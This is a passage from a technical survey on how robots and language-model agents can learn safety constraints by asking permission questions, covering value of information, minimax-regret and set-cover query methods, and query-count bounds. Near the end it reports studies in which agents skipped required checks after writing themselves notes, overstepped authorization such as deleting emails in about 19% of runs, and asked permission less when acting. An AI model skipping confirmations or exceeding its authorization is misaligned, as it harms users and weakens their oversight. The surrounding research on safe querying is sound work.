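where v is a direction in which the reward might change. The score is high if P is informative about something on which the learner has little evidence. If earlier demonstrations supplied 20 units of information about one feature's weight and half a unit about another's, an environment offering one unit about the first scores 0.05, and one offering a unit about the second scores 2.

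How much this helps depends on the available environments. Villin and colleagues tested the rewards learned after 100 demonstrations in 1,000 unseen environments. When the training environments differed from one another to uneven degrees, active choice reduced the worst-case loss by about 36% compared with cycling through them all. When they were all about equally different, the reduction was only 9%, because almost every environment provided new information. More demonstrations also cannot reveal a part of the reward that doesn't affect the expert's behaviour in any available environment.

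The same limit would apply to constraints, since a cell stays ambiguous if no available layout makes it worth crossing. A constraint learner would also have to be careful about which changes it makes. Adding a heavy load, unlike moving shelves, changes the robot's braking distance, so pooling demonstrations from loaded and empty robots could blur the learned boundary.

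## Asking only about constraints that affect the plan

An answer can remove one bit of uncertainty without changing the robot's route. Suppose the warehouse robot's quickest route for a new delivery crosses C and takes 40 seconds, while a route over cells known to be allowed takes 60. Neither route goes near A or B. A robot that avoids any cell that might be forbidden will take the longer route unless it learns that C is allowed.

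B has the highest vote entropy of the three cells, but asking about it would not change the robot's route. The probability that C is forbidden would become 0.4 or 0.2, depending on the answer, and the robot has to avoid C in either case. Asking about C has a 70% chance of opening the quick route, so it saves 14 seconds on average. Asking about A saves just as much, because exactly one of A and C is forbidden. On the expert's original trip, no question is worth asking. The shortcut there runs through both A and C, so the robot must take the detour whatever the expert answers, and none of its 1.846 bits of uncertainty affects the plan.

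Decision theorists call the expected improvement in the final decision the *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for a question q as

VoI(q) = E[V(beliefs after the answer)] − V(current beliefs),

where V is the expected utility of the best action under the given beliefs. The agent asks only if this exceeds the cost of asking.

Under this rule, the robot can still risk a violation if the penalty is finite. If entering a forbidden cell adds a 30-second penalty, driving through C without asking averages 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 49 seconds, including the penalty. Asking first lowers the average to 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46 seconds. Asking saves only three seconds, so if the expert takes longer than that to answer, the robot drives through C with a 30% chance of breaking a rule.

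In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) rule this out by never letting the robot act on a guess. They also avoid most of the planning that the formula would require by working out in advance which unknowns a good plan could involve.

### Treating unknown features as locked

Their robot has a job to do for a person, such as turning off a switch at the far end of an office. A set of features describes the office: the position of each box, whether each door is open, whether the carpet is clean. On the way to the switch the robot may change some of these, and the person may mind. The robot sorts the features into three groups:

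- *free* features, which it knows it may change, such as its own position
- *locked* features, which it knows it must not change
- *unknown* features, about which nobody has told it anything

The robot treats each unknown feature as locked until the person gives permission to change it. Each way of dividing the unknown features into free and locked is one constraint hypothesis, so ten unknown features give 1,024 hypotheses. Each hypothesis forbids any state in which a locked feature differs from its starting value. The robot always obeys the strictest hypothesis, in which all the unknown features are locked.

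The best policy under this rule is *safely optimal*. A linear program finds it, using variables x(s, a) that stand for the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

Further constraints keep the visits consistent with the environment's dynamics. Because the robot solves this program again before it acts, a badly chosen question can waste the person's time but cannot make the robot unsafe.

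The side-effect learner of Anand and Saisubramanian starts from the opposite default and treats its actions as harmless until feedback shows otherwise. A robot that treats everything unknown as locked may be unable to reach the switch.

### Dominating policies and relevant features

The office has three doors, three boxes and a carpet. If all seven are unknown, there are 128 ways to divide them into free and locked. Only a few of these lead to different behaviour:

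| Locked features | Best route to the switch | Features that the route changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move box 1, open door 2 | Box 1, door 2 |
| Carpet, box 1 | Move box 2, open door 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| Carpet, boxes 1 and 2 | Walk round the boxes, open door 2 | Door 2 |
| Carpet, door 2 | None | – |

A *dominating policy* is one that is safely optimal for at least one division of the unknown features. The office has four such policies. A *relevant feature* is an unknown feature that at least one dominating policy changes. In the office, the relevant features are the carpet, door 2, box 1 and box 2. The robot may not know whether the third box holds something fragile, but it has no reason to ask, because no dominating policy moves that box.

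To find the dominating policies without trying all 128 divisions, the algorithm builds up both lists together:

1. Find the best policy with no unknown feature locked, and note which features it changes.
2. Lock a subset of the features noted so far, starting with the smallest subsets, and find the best policy again. Note any new features that it changes.
3. Skip a subset if an earlier policy settles it. A policy that was best with fewer features locked is still best if it changes none of the extra ones.
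4. Stop when every subset of the noted features has had its turn or been skipped.

In the office, the third step removes 11 of the 16 subsets of the four relevant features, which leaves the five planning problems in the table. In the worst case, the number of planning problems still doubles with each relevant feature, so the method suits tasks where most unknown features are irrelevant.

An algorithm called Adaptive Constraint Learning applies a similar idea to a fixed list of options, ignoring those that cannot be optimal.

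A question's relevance can also change with earlier answers. Moving either box is useful only if the robot may open door 2. If the person says that door 2 and the carpet are both locked, the robot has no way to reach the switch, so asking about the boxes would be pointless.

### The query with the smallest worst-case regret

There may still be too many relevant features to ask about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that already has one safe but slow plan and may interrupt the person once, with a query about k features. The person replies "free" or "locked" for each. The robot has no probabilities for the replies, so it looks for the query with the lowest worst-case regret.

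*Regret* here is the value lost by asking one query when another of the same size would have led to a better plan. To find the worst case for a query Q, the algorithm imagines an adversary who picks a dominating policy π′ that changes at most k unknown features, and makes exactly those features free. The robot can use only the ones it asked about. The maximum regret is

MR(Q) = max over π′ of [V(π′) − V(best policy when only the features in both Q and π′ are unlocked)],

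and the *minimax-regret query* is the Q with the smallest MR(Q).

The usual quick alternative is a greedy rule called Chain of Adversaries, which Viappiani and Boutilier devised in 2009 for recommender systems. It finds the policy that would bring the largest gain if the person allowed it, puts all the features of that policy into the query, and repeats until the query is full. Zhang, Durfee and Singh adapted it to side effects and give an example with three carpets where it picks the wrong pair. Suppose the routes take these times:

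- over carpets 1 and 2, 60 seconds
- over carpet 1 alone, 61 seconds
- over carpet 3 alone, 70 seconds
- over no carpet, 80 seconds

With k = 2, the greedy rule picks the fastest route and queries the expert about carpets 1 and 2. The table shows what can go wrong with each possible query.

| Query | Worst case | Robot's time | Best time with another query | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpets 1 and 2 | Only carpet 3 is free | 80 s | 70 s | 10 s |
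| Carpets 1 and 3 | Only carpets 1 and 2 are free | 61 s | 60 s | 1 s |
| Carpets 2 and 3 | Only carpets 1 and 2 are free | 80 s | 60 s | 20 s |

The best query covers carpets 1 and 3. Permission to cross carpet 2 saves one second at most, and is useless without carpet 1. Carpet 3 is a fallback if carpet 1 is locked. The greedy rule misses this fallback because it scores each plan as if the person would say yes to all of it.

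Checking every query in this way is slow, because ten relevant features give 210 possible queries of four. So the algorithm starts with one query and adds features to its search only when an adversary would exploit them. Suppose there are ten alternative routes, each over a single carpet and each slower than the last. The best query of two features covers the two fastest routes, and the algorithm finds it by looking at only the three fastest. It also discards a query without scoring it if another query already covers at least as many of the features in that other query's worst case.

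Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method on 1,500 random grids of 6 by 6 cells. Each grid had ten carpets of unknown status. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while crossing bare floor carried a random one. The left column and top row were always bare, so the robot started with a safe path. The algorithm matched an exhaustive search in every case. The greedy rule often found the best query when k was small but did worse as k grew, and it fell furthest behind on queries of four features when all ten carpets were relevant. When k was close to the number of unknown features, every method did well because there was little left to choose.

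The greedy rule's optimism is sometimes justified. Zhang, Durfee and Singh also scored the queries by average regret, giving each feature a probability p of being free. When p was near 1, the greedy rule did as well as the minimax-regret query. When p was very low, hardly any question helped, and in between, the minimax-regret query was better. The three-carpet example shows why. If each carpet has a 50% chance of being free, asking about 1 and 3 leads to an average trip of 68 seconds, against 70.3 for the greedy query, which asks about 1 and 2. If carpets 1 and 2 each have a 95% chance and carpet 3 has 50%, the averages are 61.7 and 61.0, so the greedy query is slightly better. A robot with trustworthy probabilities should use them instead of planning for the worst case.

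### Finding any safe plan, or proving that there is none

In the original office, every route to the switch changes some unknown feature. The 2018 method cannot start there because it needs a safe plan to improve. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) address this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. The robot asks about one feature at a time and can stop once it has a safe plan or can prove that none exists. The plan must reach the goal, because otherwise standing still would count as a safe plan. Each unknown feature has a known probability of being free, and the robot aims to ask as few questions as possible on average.

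Suppose both routes to the switch begin by opening a door. One then crosses a red rug, and the other crosses a blue rug. The door has a 0.5 chance of being free, and each rug has a 0.6 chance. There is also a vase, which the robot can ignore because neither route disturbs it.

The natural approach is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about its parts. Both routes have a probability of 0.3, so say the robot picks the red one. This *most-likely-policy* rule asks first about the part with the best chance of being free, which is the rug. If the red rug is free (0.6), a question about the door settles everything, for two questions in all. If it is locked (0.4), the robot switches to the blue route and asks about the blue rug. With a 0.4 chance that rug is locked too and the robot stops after two questions. Otherwise it needs a third, about the door. The average is

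0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24 questions.

It's better to start with the door. If it is locked, both routes are closed and the robot stops after one question. If it is free, the robot asks about one rug, and about the other only if the first is locked. The average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7 questions,

which is the best possible. The most-likely-policy rule does worse because it aims only for a "yes", when half the time the quickest way to finish is a "no" about the door.

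### Two set-cover problems

Finding the best order of queries by brute force is slow because each feature can be unknown, free or locked, which gives 3ⁿ possible states of knowledge for n relevant features. Zhang, Durfee and Singh instead look at what the robot needs in order to stop asking.

To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot must find a locked feature on every route. The routes here are {door, red rug} and {door, blue rug}. A locked door covers both, as do two locked rugs. To show that a safe plan does exist, the robot needs a free feature in every *irreducible infeasible set*, meaning a minimal set of features that would close every route if all of them were locked. These blocking sets are {door} and {red rug, blue rug}. Both tasks are versions of the *set-cover problem*, in which one picks a few items that together hit every set in a collection. The robot chooses which feature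 to ask about, but the person's answer determines whether that feature helps cover the routes or the blocking sets.

The simple set-cover rule asks about the feature expected to make the most progress on both problems together:

score = P(free) × (share of remaining blocking sets that contain it) + P(locked) × (share of remaining routes that contain it).

The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and each rug scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot correctly starts with the door. Both coverage counts have a property called adaptive submodularity, which supports a guarantee for greedy choice when the robot knows which of the two problems it is solving.

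It usually doesn't know, and the simple rule can then go wrong. Suppose the door has a 0.9 chance of being free, but each rug has only 0.1. The door scores 0.55 and each rug 0.5, so the robot asks about the door. It will probably hear that the door is free and then have to ask about both rugs, for an average of

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.71 questions.

The probability that a safe route exists is only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.17, so the robot should try to rule one out by asking about the rugs first. If both are off limits (probability 0.81), it can stop without asking about the door. This strategy takes 2.09 questions on average.

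The *inverse-coverage* rule finds this order because it takes the likely outcome into account. After each possible answer, it estimates the number of questions still to come as

P(safe plan exists) × (blocking sets left) / (most that one question is expected to cover) + P(none exists) × (routes left) / (most that one question is expected to cover).

Averaged over the two possible answers, the estimate is 3.3 further questions if the robot asks about the door and 1.2 if it asks about a rug, so it asks about a rug. The figure for the door is too high, since only two other features are left to ask about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh present the estimate as a guide for ranking questions and do not claim it is an accurate count.

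### Tests with more carpets

The first tests used 6-by-6 grids with five random walls, 10 to 14 carpets, and a random probability for each carpet. Over 200 trials for each setting, both set-cover rules needed almost as few questions as the optimal order, and fewer than the alternatives. The averages were roughly 1.5 to 3 questions, so on average a robot facing 14 carpets could avoid asking about most of them. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal order took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule needed. The inverse-coverage rule came slightly closer to the optimum than the simple rule but took slightly longer.

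Zhang, Durfee and Singh then fixed the number of carpets at 14 and varied how likely they were to be free. A rule aimed only at finding a safe plan was competitive when most carpets were likely to be free, and a rule aimed only at proving impossibility was competitive when most were likely to be locked. The two rules that combined these aims were close to optimal across the whole range.

A 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls was too large to compute the optimal order of questions, so the comparison was with an oracle that knew every answer in advance and asked only the minimum needed to prove its conclusion. The grid was also too large to list every route and blocking set, so the robot searched for them for five seconds, chose its question from those it had found, and used the linear program to check whether it could stop. The inverse-coverage rule again came closest to the oracle.

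All of this evidence comes from simulated grids where correct replies were available on demand, and even 40 carpets is few compared with the number of objects in a real office.

### Where the assumptions could fail

Both methods assume that features are independent, so the robot learns nothing about one feature from an answer about another. This assumption is false in the warehouse, where "A is forbidden" implies that C is allowed. A robot that missed the connection would ask about C as well. This adds an unnecessary question but causes no accident, because the robot still won't enter C without permission. If the designer knows of a firm connection, the 2018 paper suggests building it in. For example, if all the boxes have the same status, the robot only needs to ask about one.

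Assuming a connection that does not exist is more dangerous. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested this with language-model agents that carried out 20 minor coding operations, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote itself a note. The study then supplied such notes in scenarios with much higher stakes (a median rating of 9 out of 10, against 2 for the original operations). In all eight comparisons on two Claude models, a note affected how often the agent skipped a required check more than a transcript of the same conversation did. As a compromise, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) recommends predicting a user's permissions from context and leaving the uncertain ones to the user.

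The person must also understand a feature as the robot does. "May I move box 1?" might mean pushing it aside for a minute or leaving it in the corridor. Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them by the end. This adds a possible question about each door, and the greedy rule then uses both of its questions on door 2, to find out whether it is locked and whether it must be closed afterwards. The minimax-regret query covers door 2 and the carpet, since closing a door takes only one step.

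The wording of a question can affect whether an agent acts on the answer. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), language-model agents could ask a user about a task and always received the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agents went ahead after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, 75% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, and only 33% of questions about timing. A yes-or-no answer about a single feature avoids most of this confusion if the feature corresponds to something the person would recognise.

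Neither method guards against wrong answers. Once the person calls a feature free, the robot never asks about it again, so a false "allowed" answer can lead to a violation. A false "forbidden" answer about the door would make the robot report, after one question, that the switch is out of reach. Rules that people write in advance may also work poorly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a comparison by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants had written themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

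Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that the robot's world model includes every feature its actions could change, and how. If the robot doesn't know that pushing box 1 will topple a lamp behind it, it will neither ask about the lamp nor avoid it. Treating features as locked if the robot doesn't know whether it may change them protects only features in the model. The 2020 paper also assumes that features stay as they are unless the robot changes them, which rules out an office where other people open doors.

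Uncertain movement causes a milder difficulty. If the robot's wheels slip one time in a hundred, any path beside a locked carpet has some chance of touching it, so a strict ban would exclude the path. Zhang, Durfee and Singh suggest limiting the expected number of visits to unsafe states instead, which amounts to a soft constraint.

### Permission questions by language-model agents

A language-model agent that schedules drivers or tidies a mailbox faces the same choice as the robot in the office, but nobody gives it a list of unknown features. It has to think of what might be missing and then judge whether that would affect the plan.

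Dong and colleagues have the model decide whether to ask a question by explicitly calculating the value of information. The model proposes several questions, estimates how likely each answer is and how each would change its best action, and asks only if the expected gain exceeds a set penalty for asking. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The tasks involved preferences and facts, and none had a rule that the agent must never break.

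The closest test of whether agents pick out plan-changing questions unaided is by Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as vehicle routing and staff rosters. The agent gets a short request and incomplete records, while an operator holds a few facts that the records lack. For each hidden fact, a solver computes the regret of not knowing it,

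Δ = the smallest possible value of max{loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true},

where the minimum is over all plans. The loss is 0 for an optimal plan and 1 for a plan that cannot be carried out. If Δ is zero, a single plan is best either way and the question is pointless.

Many of the facts that change the best plan have a *twin*, a similar fact about another object that doesn't change it. In one task, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the routes, though both sound equally important. As with the boxes behind door 2, a fact's importance can depend on which other facts the agent knows. A 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of zero for an agent that knows only the records and 0.141 for one that knows all the other hidden facts.

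The operator was a language model that Tang and colleagues had calibrated on 79 sessions with 19 people. It answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent could not ask whether there were any other constraints. Each of four models attempted every task once. The table gives results for the first plan submitted in each attempt, before any feedback.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not be carried out | Average loss when it had to ask | Average loss when told everything |
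|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could mostly plan well once they had the facts, so most of the loss came from facts they failed to uncover. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the twins that didn't, so they had only a weak preference for useful questions. This preference disappeared on the 17 larger tasks where the solver could compute exact regrets. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these and still learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

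About a quarter of the hidden facts added a constraint, and others changed a number, a goal or whether an object was available, so this was mainly a test of finding relevant information. The human sessions also show that real answers are less complete than Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it.

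Two other benchmarks deal with permission directly. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in which the agent could overstep its instructions, for example by deleting emails when the user had asked only for suggestions. A simulated user was available throughout and refused any proposal that went too far. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, including 14.0% of those in which they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of those in which they did not. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, the software around it, the reasoning effort and the type of task, but the agents chose when to ask, so the experiment does not prove that asking caused the difference.

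Pochampally compared how often ten models chose to ask permission when judging a proposed action with how often they did so when carrying out the same task with tools. All ten asked less often when acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% of judgments to 4.2% of runs. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action and whether the prompt mentioned permission. Still, a designer who wants to know whether an agent will ask before causing a side effect should observe it carrying out tasks rather than rely on its answers about hypothetical cases.

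The same models behaved far more reliably under written rules. Pochampally gave three of them cases where an explicit policy determined whether to act or ask, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. "Treat anything I have not mentioned as locked" is such a policy, and an agent can follow it without estimating what the user would probably allow. The agent would still have to notice every change its actions make, which is difficult on a real computer and which these short, synthetic cases did not test.

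## How many queries are needed

Suppose first that the expert answers every question with yes or no and never makes a mistake. After q questions, the learner has received one of at most 2^q sequences of answers. If it began with N constraint hypotheses and must be able to identify any of them, each hypothesis needs a sequence of its own. So 2^q must be at least N, which gives

q ≥ log₂ N.

The warehouse has four hypotheses, so no strategy is guaranteed to identify the right one in fewer than two yes-or-no questions. If some hypotheses are more likely than others, the average number of questions can be lower than log₂ N, but never lower than the entropy, which is 1.846 bits for the warehouse. The strategy that begins with the path through B and C takes 1.9 yes-or-no questions on average, the fewest possible.

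The bound comes from counting alone, so it holds for every method of choosing queries. The queries a learner can ask determine how close it can get to the bound.

### Three constraints and their costs

Suppose a robot must keep a minimum distance from people, and the limit could be any of 1,000 values from one centimetre to ten metres. The robot asks whether it may come within five metres. Either answer rules out half of the values, and the next question halves the rest. Ten questions are enough to find the limit, which matches the bound, since log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97.

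Now suppose that exactly one cell out of 64 is forbidden, perhaps because the floor there is weak. There are only 64 hypotheses, so the bound is six questions. But if the robot can ask only about single cells, each "allowed" answer rules out just one hypothesis. In the worst case it needs 63 questions, and if every cell is equally likely to be the weak one, it needs 32.5 on average. If it can ask about any group of cells at once, it can ask whether the weak cell is among a given 32, then among 16 of those that remain, and finish in six. (On a real floor, as with group testing, the group must lie along a route the robot can drive.)

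In the third case, each of n cells may be forbidden regardless of the others. There are 2ⁿ hypotheses, so the bound is n questions, and asking about each cell in turn takes exactly n. Group questions cannot improve on this in the worst case, but they can lower the average if forbidden cells are rare. With 64 cells and a 5% chance for each, the entropy is 18.3 bits, so the average could fall to about 18 questions.

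| What is unknown | Hypotheses | Lower bound | Single-position questions | Questions about any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distance limit | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One forbidden cell among 64 | 64 | 6 | 63 | 6 |
| 64 independent cells | 2⁶⁴ | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The distance limit has far more hypotheses than the single weak cell, but finding it takes far fewer questions about single positions. A designer can therefore learn little from the number of hypotheses unless the available questions can divide them evenly.

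### When a question can halve the hypotheses

*Generalized binary search* is the rule of asking whichever question splits the remaining probability most evenly. Robert Nowak's analysis of this rule for classifiers relies on two properties of the hypotheses, and the distance limit and the weak cell differ in both.

One is the *coherence parameter*, c\*. For each hypothesis, a state scores +1 if the hypothesis forbids it and −1 if the hypothesis allows it. The states have weights that add up to one, chosen so that the weighted average score is as close to zero as possible for every hypothesis at once. The largest average that remains, ignoring its sign, is c\*. For the distance limit, half the weight goes on touching the person, which every hypothesis forbids, and half on standing ten metres away, which every hypothesis allows. All the averages are zero, so c\* = 0. For the weak cell, equal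 weights are best. Each hypothesis then has one +1 and 63 −1s, so c\* is 62/64, or 0.97. When c\* is close to 1, the hypotheses may agree on almost every state, leaving no question that divides them well.

The other property the analysis needs is a chain of neighbours linking every pair of states. Two states are neighbours if only one hypothesis classifies them differently. Distances form such a chain, because a step of one centimetre crosses only one possible limit. In the other problem, moving between cells changes two classifications, so there is no chain.

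Steve Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient*, introduced in 2007, describes instead how quickly the ambiguous region shrinks as the learner approaches the truth. Take all the hypotheses that differ from the truth on at most a fraction r of the states. Find the share of states on which any two of them disagree, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio,

θ = max over r of (share of states in dispute) / r.

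If the learner knows a distance limit to within a fraction r on either side, the disputed stretch covers 2r, so θ = 2. In the problem with one weak cell, every wrong hypothesis differs from the truth on only two of the 64 cells, so r = 1/32. But together their errors cover all 64 cells, so θ = 32. With 64 independent cells, the hypotheses that are wrong about a single cell have r = 1/64, and together their errors also cover the whole floor, so θ = 64.

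The coefficient matters for a learner that takes states as they come and asks about any that are still in dispute. To get its error below ε, such a learner needs a number of answers that grows roughly as

θ × d × log(1/ε),

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of states that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for both the distance limit and the weak cell, so the difference between them comes from θ. For independent cells the formula is far too pessimistic. With d and θ both equal to 64 it gives thousands of questions, when 64 would do.

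In 2011, Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause bounded how much a greedy learner can lose by looking only one question ahead. Their result requires *adaptive submodularity*, which means that the expected benefit of a question never increases as other answers come in. The set-cover queries for safe plans rely on the same property. Benefit can be measured this way by the total probability of the hypotheses that a question eliminates. The greedy learner's average number of questions then exceeds the best possible average by at most a factor that depends on the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. Information about dock D alone isn't adaptive submodular, which is why a greedy learner could fail there.

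This guarantee compares the greedy learner only with other plans that use the same questions. For the weak cell, even the best plan restricted to single-cell questions averages 32.5 questions, so a better order can't bring the average below that. To go lower, the designer has to give the robot a better kind of question.

### Ten or twenty answers for 500 candidate rewards

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended Nowak's analysis to a learner that infers rewards. Each hypothesis is a candidate reward function, and a query asks which action the expert would take in a given state. The learner first puts states in the same group if no hypothesis recommends different actions in them, so it needs to consider only one state from each group. It usually asks about the group where the most popular action has the least support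 among the hypotheses.

If N is the number of candidates, the probability that the learner's best guess is still wrong after t answers is at most

N × (1 − λ)^t, with λ = ε × min{(1 − c\*)/2, 1/4},

where ε now stands for a quantity that depends on how often the expert errs. To get this below δ, about ln(N/δ) / λ answers are enough. The number of states does not appear in the formula, and doubling the number of candidates adds only a fixed number of questions. The result requires a chain of neighbouring states and a single best action in each state.

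It also requires the learner to overestimate the expert's error rate. If the true rate is γ\* for right answers and β\* for wrong ones, and the learner assumes γ and β, then for a uniform error rate

ε = γ\*(γ − β)/γ − β\*(γ − β)/β.

If the true error rate is 10% and the assumed rate is also 10%, ε is 0 and the bound doesn't limit the number of answers needed. For the same true rate, the best assumed rate is 25%, which gives ε = 0.4. If c\* is at most 0.5, λ is then 0.1, and finding the right one of 500 candidates with 95% confidence takes at most about 92 answers.

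Melo and Lopes tested the learner with 500 candidates, one of them always the true reward, and an expert who erred 10% of the time. The bound did not apply because the learner knew this rate exactly, but it needed far fewer than 92 answers. It identified the correct reward after about ten answers in a driving task with 16,875 states, and after about 20 in a maze of 900 cells with trap rooms. Melo and Lopes suggest that the maze was harder because its only reward was at the goal, which meant that many candidates would have led to similar behaviour. Counting the possible sequences of answers shows that telling 500 candidates apart takes at least five answers in the maze, where each answer names one of four actions, and at least four in the driving task, which has five actions.

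Choosing states by the entropy of a committee's votes worked about as well in these large tasks. In small random problems, a rule based on the expected gain from each answer did slightly worse and took many times as much computation.

These low numbers depend heavily on the list of candidates. If the reward could make any policy optimal, the maze would have 4⁹⁰⁰ hypotheses, and an answer about one cell would reveal nothing about the others. The expert would have to demonstrate an action in every cell, and choosing queries actively would bring almost no benefit, as Melo and Lopes acknowledge. The bound for PAC-EIG doesn't need a finite list of candidates, but it grows with the square of the number of states. A constraint learner also needs more queries when it widens its hypothesis class.

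### Finding the broken rule in a rejected plan

Some constraints forbid combinations of states rather than single states. For example, a nurse may work Monday night or Tuesday morning, but not both. If a manager rejects a roster that breaks this rule, splitting the roster in half may not locate the problem, because each half can be acceptable alone.

*Learning constraints through partial queries* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2023) solves this with QuAcq2, an algorithm from constraint programming, where a user describes a problem by its rules and a solver looks for a solution. QuAcq2 starts with a list of candidate rules and asks the user whether partial solutions are acceptable. Suppose a roster has eight shifts and the clash is between shifts 2 and 7. The algorithm keeps the first four shifts in place and adds the others in stages. The user accepts the first six shifts but rejects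 the first seven, so shift 7 must be part of the clash. The algorithm then keeps shift 7 in place and narrows down the first four shifts in the same way until only shift 2 is left.

If the rule involves s variables out of n, this takes at most

2 × s × log₂ n

questions. For a rule about two squares in a Sudoku grid of 81, that is about 25 questions, while there are 3,240 pairs of squares to check one by one. The algorithm then needs a few more questions to find out what the rule is, for example whether the two values must differ or one must be larger. If it could ask only about complete solutions, learning all the rules could take a number of questions exponential in the number of variables.

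To learn a full set of m rules from b candidates, QuAcq2 needs on the order of m log n + b questions. The b term is needed because an acceptable example may eliminate only one candidate, though in tests most examples eliminated many more. The table gives averages over ten runs, after the user had supplied some of the obvious rules, such as those for the rows and columns of the Sudoku.

| Problem | Candidate rules left | Rules learned | Questions |
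|---|---|---|---|
| Small logic puzzle | 324 | 9 | 82 |
| Zebra puzzle | 2,500 | 14 | 198 |
| Radio frequencies | 24,000 | 100 | 818 |
| Sudoku with irregular shapes | 16,848 | 163 | 1,744 |

This is eight to 14 questions per rule. Even so, at five seconds each, the 1,744 questions for the Sudoku would take a person almost two and a half hours. Users who can say more than yes or no can make the process much shorter. If they point to the squares that clash, the algorithm can skip the search for them, and if they name the broken rule, it can skip both stages.

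Finding the next question can also be slow. Towards the end, the algorithm needs an example that obeys every rule learned so far but breaks a remaining candidate. On the irregular Sudoku, a version that used only complete grids failed to find one within an hour. Bessiere and colleagues limited the search to one second and let the algorithm fall back on incomplete grids. This version learned every problem, and it needed at most 11% more questions on those the first version had also learned.

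The counting argument also limits how far any algorithm could improve. Suppose any two of n variables may or may not have to differ, and each variable can take at least three values. Then the learner must distinguish at least 2^(n²/4) sets of rules, so 50 variables can require 625 yes-or-no questions. If the only possible rule is that two variables must be equal, the number of questions required grows only as n log n, because a learner that knows the first variable equals the second and the second equals the third does not need to ask about the first and third. In both cases, QuAcq2 comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

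### Noisy measurements of a constraint

The counting argument assumes that one answer settles a question. But many constraints limit a quantity that the learner can only measure with noise. For example, a car maker may want at least 95% of passengers to find a ride comfortable. One passenger's opinion is weak evidence of that percentage, and the number of opinions needed depends on how close the true percentage is to 95%.

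*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for a fixed list of options, such as a set of driving controllers. Each option has a vector x of d features. The learner knows each option's reward, θᵀx, but not its constraint value, φᵀx, because the weights φ are unknown. An option is allowed if its constraint value is at most zero (any other limit can be shifted to zero). Each query returns one option's constraint value plus random noise. The learner has to find the allowed option with the highest reward, with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few queries as possible. It may try forbidden options because the trials take place in simulation.

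To be confident of its choice, the learner must rule out every alternative set of weights that would change the answer. The answer changes if the best allowed option turns out to be forbidden, or if an option with a higher reward turns out to be allowed. So only options that earn at least as much as the true best one matter. For Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, this reasoning leads to the lower bound

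expected queries ≥ 2 ln(1 / 2.4δ) × max over x of (xᵀA⁻¹x) / (φᵀx)²,

where the maximum is over those options. The matrix A = Σ λ(x) x xᵀ describes how the learner divides its queries, with a share λ(x) for each option. The numerator is the variance that one query's worth of data would leave in the estimate for x, and the denominator is the squared distance between x and the limit.

When δ = 5%, a single option with one feature equal to 1 takes at least 424 queries at a distance of 0.1 from the limit and at least 1,696 at a distance of 0.05. Halving the distance quadruples the number of queries because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of measurements.

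With several features, the difficulty of a problem, meaning the ratio in the formula under the best division of queries, is at most

d / Δ²,

where Δ is the distance to the limit of the closest option. The worst case occurs when all the options are equally close and none reveals anything about the others. With eight features and Δ = 0.1, the ratio is 800, and the lower bound is about 3,400 queries.

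### Adaptive Constraint Learning

The obvious approach is to reduce the uncertainty about all the options evenly. Lindner and colleagues prove that this matches the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Their own algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning, does better on easier problems because it stops working on options that can no longer affect the choice. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Treat every option as uncertain.
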